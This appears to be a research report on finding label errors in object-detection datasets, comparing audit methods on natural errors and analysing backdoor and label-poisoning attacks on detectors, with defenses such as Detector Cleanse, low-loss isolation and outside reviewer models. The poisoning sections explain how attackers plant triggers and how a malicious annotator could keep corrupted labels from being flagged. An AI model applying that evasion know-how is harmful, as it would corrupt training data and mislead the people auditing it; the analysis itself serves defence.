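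| List and detector | Method | Cityscapes | COCO | KITTI | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, Cascade R-CNN | Confidence ranking | 32.8 | 24.8 | 29.3 | 9.7 |
| | MetaDetect | 27.1 | 23.7 | 23.1 | 9.1 |
| | ObjectLab, adapted | 31.8 | 27.9 | 24.5 | 9.7 |
| | Loss inspection | 26.0 | 19.2 | 22.9 | 9.6 |
| Strict, Grounding DINO | Confidence ranking | 28.8 | 33.8 | 28.8 | 30.2 |
| | MetaDetect | 26.3 | 34.6 | 40.7 | 30.9 |
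| | ObjectLab, adapted | 24.4 | 23.8 | 25.4 | 22.4 |
| Strict, Cascade R-CNN | Loss inspection | 16.4 | 15.5 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

When the methods use the same detector, the confidence ranking loses most of its lead. ObjectLab is ahead on COCO, and all four methods score between 9.1 and 9.7 on VOC. Loss inspection's very low VOC score in the main comparison is therefore mostly due to the detector. Loss inspection still comes last on the other three datasets, though only by a fraction of a point on KITTI.

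The confidence ranking scores lower on the strict list, even though that list contains the more obvious errors, probably because of how flags are scored. The number of candidates on COCO is about the same for both lists, so the evaluation did not remove the small candidates. A flag on a missing pedestrian 30 pixels high therefore counts as correct on the loose list but as a false alarm on the strict one.

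On KITTI, MetaDetect's F1 rises from 24.3 to 40.7 with the stricter list. A plausible explanation is that KITTI's annotators left many distant objects unlabeled, which would have trained MetaDetect's second model to rate predictions of small objects as likely false, an advantage when small objects don't count. The gain depends on the detector, though. With Cascade R-CNN and the stricter list, MetaDetect's F1 on KITTI is 20.5, compared with 20.2 for the confidence ranking.

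### Why simulated errors are easier

Loss inspection reached a maximum F1 of 56.6% on simulated errors in BDD100k with clean training labels and 36.0% with corrupted ones. On natural errors, it reached between 9.6% and 26.0%. Penquitt and colleagues report a significant gap between synthetic and real errors for all the methods. The gap is less clear for the confidence ranking, which had an F1 of 34% to 59% on natural errors and 47% to 48% on simulated deletions in BDD100k.

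These comparisons mix different images, detectors and matching rules. There seems to be no test of the same methods with the same detector on both simulated and natural errors in the same images, so nobody has measured how much each cause below contributes.

#### A different mix of errors

Schubert and colleagues simulated the four corruptions in equal numbers, but on the loose list for Cityscapes, 68% of the errors are deletions, 31% are shifts and 1% are relabelings. In the BDD100k test with clean training labels, loss inspection did well on insertions and relabelings but reached an F1 of only 42% for deletions and 17% for shifts. Since nearly all the Cityscapes errors are deletions or shifts, loss inspection's score of 26% there is roughly what one would expect from the simulation.

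The natural shifts should, if anything, be easier to notice than the simulated ones, which had an IoU between 0.4 and 0.7 with the correct box. The 2026 lists include a natural shift only if its IoU is at most 0.5.

#### Small and hidden objects

Simulated deletions remove only boxes around objects that an annotator had noticed, while natural deletions usually involve objects that the annotator overlooked or did not bother to label. Such objects tend to be small, partly hidden or tightly packed, and detectors miss them for the same reasons.

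On COCO's loose list, 80% of the deletions are less than 40 pixels high, and on KITTI 95% are. Grounding DINO's average precision on COCO is 62.1 for large objects but 23.3 for small ones. Both detectors in the benchmark also predict fewer small boxes than the new labels contain.

#### Labeling rules

Many of the deletions on the loose list would not have been mistakes under the original rules. KITTI's annotators marked some areas as "don't care" and did not label the individual objects there. About 71% of KITTI's deletions lie in these areas, and excluding those deletions reduces the count from 22,710 to 6,650.

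COCO's annotators could draw one box around a crowd or a pile of fruit, while the new annotators boxed every item. Labeled apples rose from 239 to 1,186, and labeled carrots from 371 to 2,039. Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit labeling rules for COCO and KITTI, so they wrote their own after inspecting the data. An auditor who wants to keep the original rules would consider many of the flags counted as correct a waste of time.

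Labeling rules also shape what a detector learns. YOLOv8 trained on KITTI's original labels scored 74.7 mAP on the original labels but 26.7 on the new ones. Training on the new labels instead raised mAP on the new labels by 27.5 points and lowered it on the original labels by 43.4. A detector that has learned to ignore distant cars will not flag their missing labels. Randomly deleting labels doesn't teach a detector to ignore a kind of object, because similar objects keep their labels elsewhere in the data.

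The difference between the benchmark's two detectors is consistent with this explanation. Grounding DINO, which was not trained on KITTI's labels in this test, produced unmatched predictions for nearly all the errors in KITTI. Cascade R-CNN, which was trained on KITTI, did so for only 62%. This support is weak, however, because Cascade R-CNN also produced only about an eighth as many candidates.

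#### Ambiguity and missing answers

For natural errors, the answer list is partly subjective. Half of VOC's deletions and 27% of COCO's have a p between 0.5 and 0.8, so a sizable minority of the votes went against the listed class. Typical cases involve distant figures, poor light, or vehicles that could be cars or vans.

The answer list is also incomplete. Based on the experts' search, VOC has an estimated 2,700 visible objects missing from both the original and new labels, compared with 3,654 deletions on the loose list. A confident prediction on one of these unlisted objects is useful to a reviewer but counts as a false alarm. The problem is smaller on COCO, which has about 2,000 such objects compared with 16,219 listed deletions.

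The rarity of errors matters less than one might expect. On VOC, errors made up only 0.4% of Grounding DINO's unmatched predictions, but ranking those predictions by confidence still reached an F1 of 44.1%. Most of the harmless candidates evidently had very low confidence and so ranked near the bottom.

### Other tests on real errors

A year earlier, Penquitt and colleagues had tried a smaller version of the same approach, called REC✓D (pronounced "rechecked"), on the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. The original labels contained 896 pedestrians. The new annotation revealed 228 deletions and 156 shifts among people at least 25 pixels high and outside the "don't care" areas. Other choices of minimum height, area and agreement gave between 42 and 683 deletions in the same images.

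The main test of the methods used a list of 330 errors. YOLOX's predictions covered at most 186 of these, and Cascade R-CNN's at most 260. The paper's figure of 44% undetected errors is therefore for YOLOX, while Cascade R-CNN missed 21%. When smaller and less certain pedestrians were included, the undetected share rose to up to 66%.

MetaDetect did better than YOLOX's confidence ranking but worse than Cascade R-CNN's. ObjectLab did much worse than either detector's confidence alone. Penquitt and colleagues suspect the cause was their adaptation of ObjectLab, which removed its confidence threshold of 0.95. As in the 2026 benchmark, no method consistently beat confidence alone.

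The two studies share four authors and one dataset, so they are not independent. One of these authors, Matthias Rottmann, also helped develop loss inspection and MetaDetect, so a bias against those methods seems unlikely.

Their counts of insertions are harder to reconcile. The 2025 study reports 85 false pedestrian boxes in the original labels. In 2026, reviewers of a KITTI validation set with the same number of images and pedestrians rejected only 45 boxes across all seven classes. The count of 45 includes only boxes without a counterpart in the new labels, and people checked each one. The count of 85 comes from a comparison with the new labels, so it may include boxes around real people whom the voters did not consider pedestrians, such as someone sitting down.

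The 2025 study also compared ways for people to review the flagged boxes. Asking eleven people the single question "Is the object a pedestrian?" took 38 seconds per box and introduced several hundred new errors, more than it removed. Asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing took 57 seconds per box but worked better. Careless review can therefore leave the dataset worse off even when the ranking is good.

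Evidence from other teams is more limited but consistent with the benchmark results. Tkachenko and colleagues measured a precision and recall of 34% for ObjectLab on re-annotated COCO images, which gives an F1 of 34%. This is close to the adapted version's 30.8% on COCO, although one figure counts images and the other counts boxes. Tkachenko and colleagues and Schubert and colleagues reached a precision of just over 70% in their best top-100 and top-200 lists. This is compatible with the low benchmark scores because such short lists include only the most suspicious cases.

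*AutoVDC* (2025) presents a tool that checks labels with vision-language models, which process images and text together. Its tests used added noise, but the tool also repeatedly flagged 39 KITTI labels that turned out to be wrong. Some boxes were badly placed, some marked objects almost completely hidden from the camera, and some had the wrong class, such as a van labeled "car". These categories do not include deletions, the most common error on the 2026 loose list. The count also does not measure how many errors the tool missed.

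## Deliberately deleted, inserted and relabeled boxes

A detector can learn an error that an attacker has built into the boxes, just as it can learn from incomplete labels to ignore distant cars. Researchers call such an error a backdoor if it appears only when the image contains a trigger.

Loss inspection, CLOD and ObjectLab all look for conflict between labels and predictions, but the predictions of a model that has learned the attacker's rule agree with the corrupted labels. A model trained on corrupted boxes should therefore flag fewer of them when the corruption is more regular. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on boxes, but experiments measuring how well the attacks work provide many of the numbers needed.

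### Which boxes the attacks change

Chan and colleagues' four attacks use a half-transparent checkerboard patch as the trigger and "person" as the target class. The success rate is the share of patches or objects in the test images for which the attack works, counting only predictions with a confidence above 0.5. The ranges cover results on VOC and COCO.

| Attack | Change to a poisoned image | Images poisoned | Success, Faster R-CNN | Success, YOLOv3 |
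|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | A patch at a random place, with a new "person" box around it | 10% | 95.4–98.1% | 95.8–98.3% |
| Disappearance | A patch on every person, and no "person" boxes | 20% | 67.3–80.0% | 55.3–57.4% |
| Regional misclassification | A patch on every other object, whose box becomes "person" | 30% | 62.8–88.2% | 59.4–75.7% |
| Global misclassification | One patch in the corner of the image, and every box becomes "person" | 30% | 47.4–61.5% | 48.5–75.7% |

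Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 10%. Deletion had higher success rates in newer experiments. In *ODPure*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10% to 30% of the training images and reached success rates of 69.3% to 81.7% with Faster R-CNN and 96.5% to 99.9% with YOLOv5.

Deletion also works without a target class. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) put a small white patch on randomly chosen COCO objects of any class and set the width and height of their boxes to zero. The poisoning rate was 5%, apparently of objects rather than images. On test images with the patch, the Faster R-CNN trained on this data had an mAP of 10.6, compared with 35.2 for one trained on clean data. On clean images, the difference was only half a point.

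Luo and colleagues argue that their attack would pass human inspection because annotators often miss objects. The many missing boxes that Penquitt and colleagues found in 2026 support this. But a one-line check of the label file can find boxes of zero size, so an attacker would do better to delete the entry.

In two other attacks, the attacker trains the detector and hands over the finished model. One of them, *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (Shin, 2024), uses a trigger too faint for people to notice. Its success rates were at least 98% for deletion, 95% for relabeling and 87% for insertion. Training uses both a clean and an altered version of the data, so there is no poisoning rate to compare with the others.

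*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) pastes photographs of a mug into images at different sizes, angles and positions, and trains a DETR detector on the result. It poisons 30% of the images for relabeling and 70% for deletion. The six attack goals include deleting every box, inserting boxes with random classes and replacing each class with the next one on the list. With the mug in a fixed position, success rates ranged from 83% to 100%.

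In both cases, the poisoned labels may never reach an auditor, but the finished model can still affect an audit if a team downloads it and uses it as the starting point for its auditor model. Chan and colleagues trained detectors on poisoned COCO images and then fine-tuned them on clean VOC images. The insertion attack still worked in more than 92% of cases and the deletion attack in 51% to 63%, while the success rates of the two relabeling attacks dropped below 19%.

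Some attacks alter only the images and leave every box correct, so a label audit cannot detect them. *Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) describes one such attack, which had a success rate of over 92% at a poisoning rate of 5%.

### When the loss reverses

The share of boxes with a given feature that have the wrong label, r, is a much better measure of how regular a corruption is than the poisoning rate. If 100 boxes in a dataset of 100,000 show a checkerboard patch and 90 of them have the wrong class, only 0.09% of all boxes are wrong, but r is 90% for the patch.

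Suppose the wrong labels all name the same class and the model has learned how often each label goes with the feature. As in the argument behind Proposition 1, it then gives the wrong class a probability of r and the true class at most 1 − r. The loss is −log r for a wrong label and at least −log(1 − r) for a correct one:

| Boxes with the feature that are wrong (r) | Loss of a wrong label | Loss of a correct label |
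|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.6 |

When more than 50% of the objects with a patch have false labels, the ranking by suspicion reverses. If 90 of 100 cars with a patch are labeled "person", loss inspection ranks the ten correct "car" labels as far more suspicious than the 90 false ones. A reviewer would see that the ten are cars and dismiss the flags as false alarms.

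The table describes an ideal model. Real detectors learn some features much better than others, so how far the table applies depends on which features the attacker ties the corruption to.

#### Random corruption

Random errors have about the same r for every feature. If 5% of all labels are wrong at random, about 5% of the labels on red cars, small cars and cars at night are wrong too. No feature predicts the errors, so their loss stays high unless the model memorizes them one by one. Most tests of the audit methods simulate this situation.

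#### A natural feature

An annotation contractor who cannot edit the images has to use something already in them as a backdoor trigger. The closest published attack targets multi-label classifiers, which list the classes present in an image without locating them. In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) change only the labels of training images that contain a specific combination of classes. When that combination appears in a new image, the trained classifier can report an object that isn't there or name one wrongly.

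In street scenes, a contractor could delete the pedestrian's box in every frame that also contains a bicycle and a traffic light. Whether the audit catches this depends on who else labels such frames. If the contractor labels a fifth of them and honest annotators label the rest, r is 20%. The table then gives a background loss of 1.6 for a deleted pedestrian and an object loss of 0.22 for a labeled one, so the deletions still stand out. The contractor could reach an r of 100% by labeling the whole dataset, or by choosing a feature that occurs only in their own share of the images, such as the buses of one city.

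A combination of objects is also harder to learn than a checkerboard, because it looks different in every frame and may lie far from the box in question. In the global misclassification attack, a single patch in the corner of the image changed the class of objects elsewhere in it, which suggests that detectors can use distant cues. In three of the four tests, however, the single patch succeeded less often than a patch on each object. It is not known whether a detector would learn a natural combination as well.

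Other attacks on image classifiers also corrupt only the labels. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attacker gives selected training images false labels, then activates the backdoor by slightly changing a new image. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* also describes a backdoor planted through labels alone, and notes that this could happen in crowd-sourced annotation. Because the training images are unchanged, an auditor could not detect such an attack by looking for a visible trigger in them.

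#### An added trigger

When an attacker can edit images, honest labels don't dilute the rule. Only the attacker's images contain the checkerboard, so every box with a patch has the label the attacker gave it, and r is 100% even if the attacker controls only a few images. In the regional misclassification attack, every object with a patch is labeled "person", so there are no correctly labeled exceptions for the model to learn from or for the audit to flag by mistake.

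### Why held-out predictions do not help

Held-out predictions protect an audit against labels that a model has memorized one at a time. But the poisoned images all share a trigger, so what a model learns from some of them applies to the others.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a trigger and a corrupted box. A random five-fold split puts about 20 of them in each fold, so the model that audits each fold trains on about 80. Its training data has the same 1% poisoning rate as the full dataset. Ten folds would make the problem slightly worse, because each model would train on about 90.

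Chan and colleagues measure attack success by adding the trigger to test images that the detector has not trained on. An auditor model scoring a held-out fold is in nearly the same position. An attack succeeds when the prediction matches the label the attacker would have written, so the published success rates roughly estimate the share of corrupted boxes that the auditor would accept.

In regional misclassification, the boxes that changed class had an average confidence above 0.86. At that confidence, a false "person" label on a car with a patch would have a classification loss of about 0.15, compared with 4.6 for the car labeled "bicycle" in the street scene. CLOD would score the false label at about 0.89, close to the 0.92 for a correct pedestrian label predicted at 0.9. ObjectLab would find no confident "car" prediction to contradict the label. These scores are calculated from the reported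 confidences, and nobody has measured them in an audit.

Some corrupted boxes would still conflict with the predictions. With Faster R-CNN on VOC, the relabeling attack failed on about 12% of the objects. The detector must have missed some of these, so it gave the correct class to a smaller share. Chan and colleagues attribute the lower success rate on COCO partly to small objects that the detector cannot find.

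Even a few such flags could expose the attack. A reviewer who sees the same checkerboard in ten flagged images can tell that the label errors are connected, but one who only corrects box after box might fix all ten without noticing the pattern. Chan and colleagues also found that the insertion and relabeling attacks worked with the patch at 10% opacity, which made it almost invisible.

Splitting the data by source could restore some of the protection. If the dataset records who labeled or uploaded each image, the auditor can keep all the images from one source in the same fold, so that the model scoring a malicious contractor's images has trained only on other people's labels. This works only if the attacker is confined to one source, and there seems to be no published test of it.

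### Insertions and deletions

A learned trigger changes the score of an inserted box the most. A randomly inserted pedestrian box on an empty road gets a CLOD score of 0.04 because the detector predicts nothing there. In the generation attack, more than 95% of the boxes that the trigger produced on test images had a confidence above 0.98. At that confidence, the CLOD score is 0.98, higher than for many real pedestrians, and the classification loss is 0.02. The trigger changes ObjectLab's score less, since ObjectLab gives inserted boxes on empty road a score near 1 even without a trigger.

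These insertions might be easier to find without a model. Chan and colleagues set the generated boxes to 30 by 60 pixels. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the 5,000 training images of VOC 2007 would contain about 500 "person" boxes of exactly this size, which counting boxes by their dimensions would reveal. Shin's insertion attack avoids this pattern by varying the dimensions.

Evidence of a deleted box depends on the detector. When the disappearance attack succeeded, the detector's confidence for people with a patch averaged below 0.22, and it was below 0.15 for more than 80% of them. Without the patch, it averaged above 0.75. If we treat confidence as the probability of an object, the background loss is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.22 and 1.4 at 0.75.

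Most of the deleted people would fall below the confidence thresholds of loss inspection (0.25) and ObjectLab (0.95), so they would not become candidates in either method. CLOD and a plain confidence ranking would keep them if the detector outputs weak predictions for them, but would rank them below every unlabeled object that the detector finds with more confidence. Many of those objects would be natural deletions.

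The disappearance attack failed on at least 20% of the people in the original experiments. If the attack succeeds 80% of the time, a held-out detector could still predict up to 200 of 1,000 deleted pedestrians with a confidence above 0.5. At the 99.9% success rate that Zeng and colleagues report for YOLOv5 on COCO, it would predict only about one. A stronger detector would normally be better for auditing labels, but here it may also have learned the deletion rule more completely.

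If an attacker deletes the boxes of only some pedestrians marked with the patch, the marked pedestrians' remaining boxes cause false alarms. Their labels are correct, but a detector that has learned to treat the patch as background gives those labels a low probability. Loss inspection and CLOD would then score these boxes like inserted ones.

### How many poisoned images it takes

This applies only once the model has learned the trigger. At a low enough poisoning rate, a label tied to a trigger should look no different from a random error, so an audit has a fair chance of flagging it. The experiments show only roughly at what poisoning rate this changes.

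Most of the successful attacks poisoned between 5% and 30% of the data. Even 5% of COCO's 118,000 training images is about 5,900 images. Chan et al. and Luo et al. both found that attacks succeed more often at higher poisoning rates, and Luo et al. also found that accuracy on clean images falls as the rate rises.

The lowest poisoning rate with a reported result is 1%, or roughly 160 of about 16,000 training images, for a deletion attack on sheep in the combined VOC 2007 and 2012 data. The attack made 37.2% of the sheep disappear, compared with 4.7% for a clean detector shown the same patch. Chan and colleagues attribute the weak result to the small number of sheep, but the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the lower poisoning rate. It also doesn't show how well insertion, which seems easier to learn, would work with a similar number of poisoned images.

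At a success rate of 37.2%, up to 63% of the deletions could still conflict with held-out predictions. Attacks therefore tend to become harder to find as they become more effective, because both depend on how well a model has learned the trigger. That weaker attacks are easier to find is only limited reassurance, because a detector that misses a third of marked pedestrians would be dangerous, and the final detector may train for longer or on more data than the auditor model did.

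That difference could also help the auditor. On randomly corrupted driving images, Schubert and colleagues found that an auditor model trained on an eighth of the data did better than one trained on all of it. In the example with 100 poisoned images, a random eighth would contain only about 12 of them, which may be too few to learn from even though the poisoning rate would still be 1%. This is only a suggestion, because it is not known whether detectors need a certain number of poisoned images or a certain share in the training set.

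A trigger can also be too faint to learn. In a relabeling experiment, Liu and colleagues added a weak pattern to the images instead of pasting over the pixels. The detector could not detect the pattern reliably and assigned the target class to ordinary objects. It classified only 40% to 60% of the objects in clean images correctly, compared with over 90% for a clean detector. A team would notice such a drop before deploying the model. The model's predictions would also be a poor basis for auditing the labels, since they would conflict with many correct ones.

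### Tests on poisoned data

A brief search found no published test of loss inspection, CLOD or ObjectLab on detection data with a backdoor. Most backdoor defenses for object detectors work after training. Zeng and colleagues divide existing defenses into those that scan a detector's output and those that inspect the trained model. Their own method cleans the images that a deployed detector receives. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) uses a small set of trusted images to check whether a trained model has a backdoor, then tries to remove any it finds.

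Detector Cleanse may be the easiest method for an auditor to adapt. Chan and colleagues developed it to recognize triggers in the images that a deployed detector receives. It blends each predicted box with 100 samples from clean objects and measures how evenly the detector spreads its probability over the classes. Blending makes the prediction for a normal box less certain. A trigger that inserts or relabels boxes keeps the prediction on the target class, while one that deletes boxes makes the prediction unusually uncertain.

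With a middle threshold, Detector Cleanse correctly classified 83% to 91% of 1,000 test images, half of which were poisoned, and its false alarm rate was about 5%. An auditor could train a detector on the suspect data and run the same check on the training images, but nobody appears to have tried this. At that false alarm rate, if only 1% of the training images were poisoned, the check would flag about five clean images for every poisoned one, even if it caught all the poisoned images.

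#### Evidence from image classification

The other evidence comes from image classification, and it may not carry over to boxes.

I found no test of confident learning on backdoored images either, but the method's rules suggest that it would count an image as correctly labeled if a learned trigger made the model confident in the false label. Its estimate of the number of errors would also be too low, because it comes from the same counts.

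Poisoned examples often have a low loss early in training, because a model learns them more easily than clean ones. A plausible reason is that the trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, while real objects vary. Zhao and Wressnegger describe several defenses that build on this low early loss, some of which split the training data at a fixed loss threshold. Random label errors often have a high loss early on, since a network has to memorize each one separately and tends to do so late.

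The early drop in loss undermines two precautions that work against random errors. Stopping the auditor's training early may keep it from memorizing individual labels, but it could already have learned the trigger by then. Bhaskar and colleagues' filter, which trains on the boxes with the lowest loss, would probably keep the poisoned ones and discard difficult but correct labels.

Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defense for classifiers, isolates the training examples whose loss falls unusually early and treats them as probably poisoned. According to *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), it then continues training while maximizing the loss on these examples, so that the model ignores the poisoned features.

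Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, trains a reference model to recognize poisoned examples, rather than clean ones as some earlier defenses do. They argue that this is significantly easier because a model learns a backdoor more readily than the real classes.

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) describes a more active test for classification data, called confusion training. The defender mixes the suspect data with a few trusted images that have random labels. The random labels prevent the model from learning what the classes normally look like, but it still learns the link between the trigger and the target class because the trusted images contain no trigger. The resulting model no longer fits the clean images but still predicts the given labels of the poisoned ones, so agreement between the model and a label can be evidence of tampering.

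Label-only backdoors may need a separate approach. *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification* (2024) proposes one based on differences in how the model's weights converge during training.

An auditor could apply low-loss isolation to boxes by recording the loss of every label during the first few passes through the data. Inserted and relabeled boxes with a trigger might then have some of the lowest losses. Labels of large, clearly visible cars would also have low losses because a detector learns them quickly too, and there are far more of them. The auditor would therefore need a second criterion, such as a patch that recurs in many of the low-loss boxes.

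Low-loss isolation would have the most trouble with deletion, the corruption that hides pedestrians from the detector, because a deleted box leaves no label whose loss could fall. If the detector learns to treat a person with a patch as background, that region has a low loss, but so does nearly every region of sky, road and wall in the dataset.

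## Auditing with a model not trained on the suspect data

A detector that has learned to treat people marked with a trigger patch as background is little help in finding their deleted labels. A detector trained on other data should still find those people, so its predictions conflict with the label file as they would after a random deletion. This works only if the trigger leaves the object recognizable, the outside detector was trained to detect the object's class, and nobody has poisoned that detector with the same trigger.

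The sheep experiment by Chan and colleagues provides some evidence for the first requirement, since the patch hid only 4.7% of the sheep from a clean detector.

### Evidence from image classification

There seems to be no published test of an outside auditor on poisoned boxes. The closest results are for image classifiers, in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). CLIP is a public model, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, that estimates how well a text fits an image. As in loss inspection, Xu and colleagues compute the classification loss of each training image's label, using CLIP as the auditor model.

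With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, 11 attacks had an average success rate of 97.2%. After Xu and colleagues separated the suspicious images and retrained the classifier, that average fell to 0.2%. Two of the attacks changed only labels, as an annotation contractor could, and their success rates fell to 0.5% and 0%. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which flags images with unusually low loss early in training, left both success rates above 99%.

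These figures describe the retrained classifier, not the share of poisoned images that CLIP identified. The method also flags an image as suspicious if the classifier trained on the poisoned data has a very low loss on it after five epochs. This second rule may explain why the defense still worked with a CLIP model that was only 7.5% accurate, but neither rule can detect a deleted box.

### Detectors trained on trusted labels

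The most direct way to get a model not trained on the suspect data is to have trusted people label a sample of images and train a detector on those alone. The auditor then scores the suspect labels using the detector's losses or predictions. In an experiment by Schubert and colleagues, a detector trained on 1,556 cleanly labeled driving images matched one trained on eight times as many, at least for random errors.

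Most of the work is labeling. Their test images had about 19 labels each, so a set of 1,556 images would contain roughly 30,000 boxes. Penquitt and colleagues paid people to draw boxes around pedestrians in KITTI, and each box took 44 seconds. At that speed, drawing the boxes would take about 370 hours, and the two-question check described earlier would add about 480 hours.

The images in the sample can come from the suspect dataset as long as trusted people relabel them from scratch. A few may contain the trigger, but training on them with correct labels should teach the detector to ignore it. The starting weights must also be clean, because a backdoor in a downloaded model can survive fine-tuning.

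In *AutoVDC*, a Mercedes-Benz team used DETR detectors to propose possible label errors. The results allow a rough comparison of clean and corrupted training labels. A detector trained on clean KITTI labels proposed errors with a precision of 72% and a recall of 96%. On nuImages, another driving dataset, a detector trained on labels with about 15% injected errors had a precision of 19% and a recall of 86%. The training labels don't explain all of the difference, because the nuImages test set also had more classes and half the error rate, and the team removed heavily occluded objects only from KITTI.

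Trusted labels can also train a model to find errors directly. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes a method that deliberately changes labels and trains a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, to find the changes. The method helped uncover 459 real errors in Cityscapes. If the starting labels were poisoned, the model would probably learn to treat the attacker's labels as correct.

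### Open-vocabulary detectors

An open-vocabulary detector, such as Grounding DINO, needs no trusted labels. The auditor enters the dataset's class names, runs the detector over every image and matches its boxes with the suspect labels. The mismatches indicate the type of error, as in CLOD's clusters. This takes only one pass over the images and no training, so reviewers' time is likely to be the main expense.

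In the 2026 benchmark, ranking Grounding DINO's unmatched predictions by confidence gave the best overall results on natural errors. SAM 3, a newer candidate from Meta, outlines every object that matches a short phrase. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) report in *SAM 3* that the model reached an average precision of 48.8 on LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system. That test did not measure how well SAM 3 finds label errors.

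General-purpose vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can also output boxes. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) found in *Roboflow100-VL* that these models detected objects less well than specialized open-vocabulary detectors. They suggested that one reason is that the models don't give each box a confidence score, which an auditor would also want for ranking candidates. These models are therefore more useful for checking boxes that another model has proposed.

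### Vision-language models as reviewers

AutoVDC compares a detector's predictions with the labels and passes every mismatch to a vision-language model. The software draws the doubtful box on the image, crops the area around it and prompts the model to judge whether the box contains the named class and, if so, fits well enough. The table shows the share of injected errors that each model confirmed on KITTI, counting only those the detector had flagged.

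| Reviewer model | Deletion | Insertion | Relabeling | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| ViP-LLaVA | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, fine-tuned with explanations | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The results in the insertion column are the most encouraging. A reviewer model given the crop can often distinguish a box with no pedestrian in it from a box around a real pedestrian that the detector missed, which is difficult with loss inspection and CLOD.

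The deletion column needs more cautious interpretation. For the other corruptions, the right answer is "no", but for a deletion the software asks about a predicted box, so "yes" confirms the error. A model inclined to answer "yes" would do well on deletions and badly on shifts, as DeepSeek-VL2 and the untuned Llama do.

With the fine-tuned Llama, the whole system had 92% recall and 94% precision on KITTI. On nuImages, with the weaker detector, recall and precision were both just under 80%, compared with 44% and 30% for the untuned Llama. The fine-tuning data contained errors injected in the same way as the test errors, which probably helped. On KITTI's original labels, 39 of the system's 71 flags (55%) were genuine errors. All these models are now well over a year old, and the developers expect newer ones to need less fine-tuning.

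AutoVDC notes that a detector may learn consistent label errors and then fail to flag them for review. If the detector runs first, the vision-language model never checks those labels, however good it is. An audit against deliberate corruption should therefore use a detector not trained on the suspect data, or send every label to the vision-language model.

#### Reviewing every label

In *ClipGrader*, Lu, Bian and Shah (2025) adapted CLIP to grade labels. The resulting model, also called ClipGrader, can check every box without a separate detector. The software draws a box in magenta on a crop, and the model chooses among descriptions such as "a good bounding box of" a car, "a bad bounding box of" a car, and background. They trained it with existing COCO labels as good examples and shifted copies, with an IoU of 0.5 to 0.8, as bad ones.

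| COCO labels used for training | Accuracy | Good labels accepted | Shifted labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91% | 84.7% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 87% | 73.1% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 84% | 70.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 77% | 61.2% | 8.2% |

One percent of COCO is about 1,200 images, which many teams could label themselves. But even the best version of ClipGrader rejects about 15% of good labels, so if 0.5% of all boxes were shifted, only about 3% of the boxes it flagged would be wrong. Training took up to 15 passes of two to three hours each on six A100 GPUs. ClipGrader also can't find deleted boxes.

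SAM 3's developers trained a reviewer model that checks an image with all the boxes for one phrase, such as "pedestrian", and judges whether any matching object lacks a box. It doesn't need a proposed box for the missing object. Measured against the majority vote of other annotators, its accuracy averaged 81.1%, compared with 81.8% for human annotators. A second model, which judges whether each outline is good, scored 77.7%, compared with 75.0% for people.

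Carion and colleagues used these models to check SAM 3's own output, but an auditor could give them suspect boxes from another source instead. Training the models took a lot of human work, with about 10 million high-quality judgments for the final stage. The models roughly doubled the team's annotation speed.

Running an existing reviewer model can be cheap. *Attend to Evidence* (2026) reports a cost of about $30 to check the boxes in its training data with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In *VIGOR* (2026), three models running locally on eight GPUs took about 24 hours to check all the annotations, which involved 35,748 decisions about proposed outlines.

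### Unfamiliar objects and local rules

Outside models work best on objects that are common in their own training data. Robicheaux and colleagues collected 100 datasets with unusual content, such as X-rays, aerial images and industrial defects. Grounding DINO scored 16 mAP on these, compared with 49.2 on an older collection of more familiar objects. It scored below 2 on difficult medical datasets. ClipGrader was only about 11% accurate on classes absent from its fine-tuning data, often treating the objects as background.

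Fine-tuning the auditing model on a little trusted data helps. With ten labeled examples per class, a fine-tuned Grounding DINO was the best detector in the comparison. In a new domain, SAM 3's reviewer for missing objects was usually worse than people, but it matched them after training on a few thousand examples from that domain.

Labeling rules are harder to separate from errors. If a dataset's annotators skipped distant cars by rule, an outside detector still flags every one. The effect shows in Grounding DINO's mAP on KITTI, which Penquitt and colleagues measured at 29.2 with the original labels and 39.4 with their more complete ones. The outside detector finds much of what the annotators left out, but its output doesn't show whether they were following a rule, made a mistake or omitted the objects on purpose.

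Giving the outside model written labeling instructions has not worked reliably. In tests by Robicheaux and colleagues, adding annotator instructions improved Qwen2.5-VL but made Gemini 2.5 Pro considerably worse. Fine-tuning on trusted labels can teach a detector the local rules, but it may then also ignore objects those rules exclude. Reviewers could instead leave the outside model unchanged and dismiss its flags in groups, such as all cars below a certain size. A group would deserve a closer look if most similar objects do have labels.

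### Small objects

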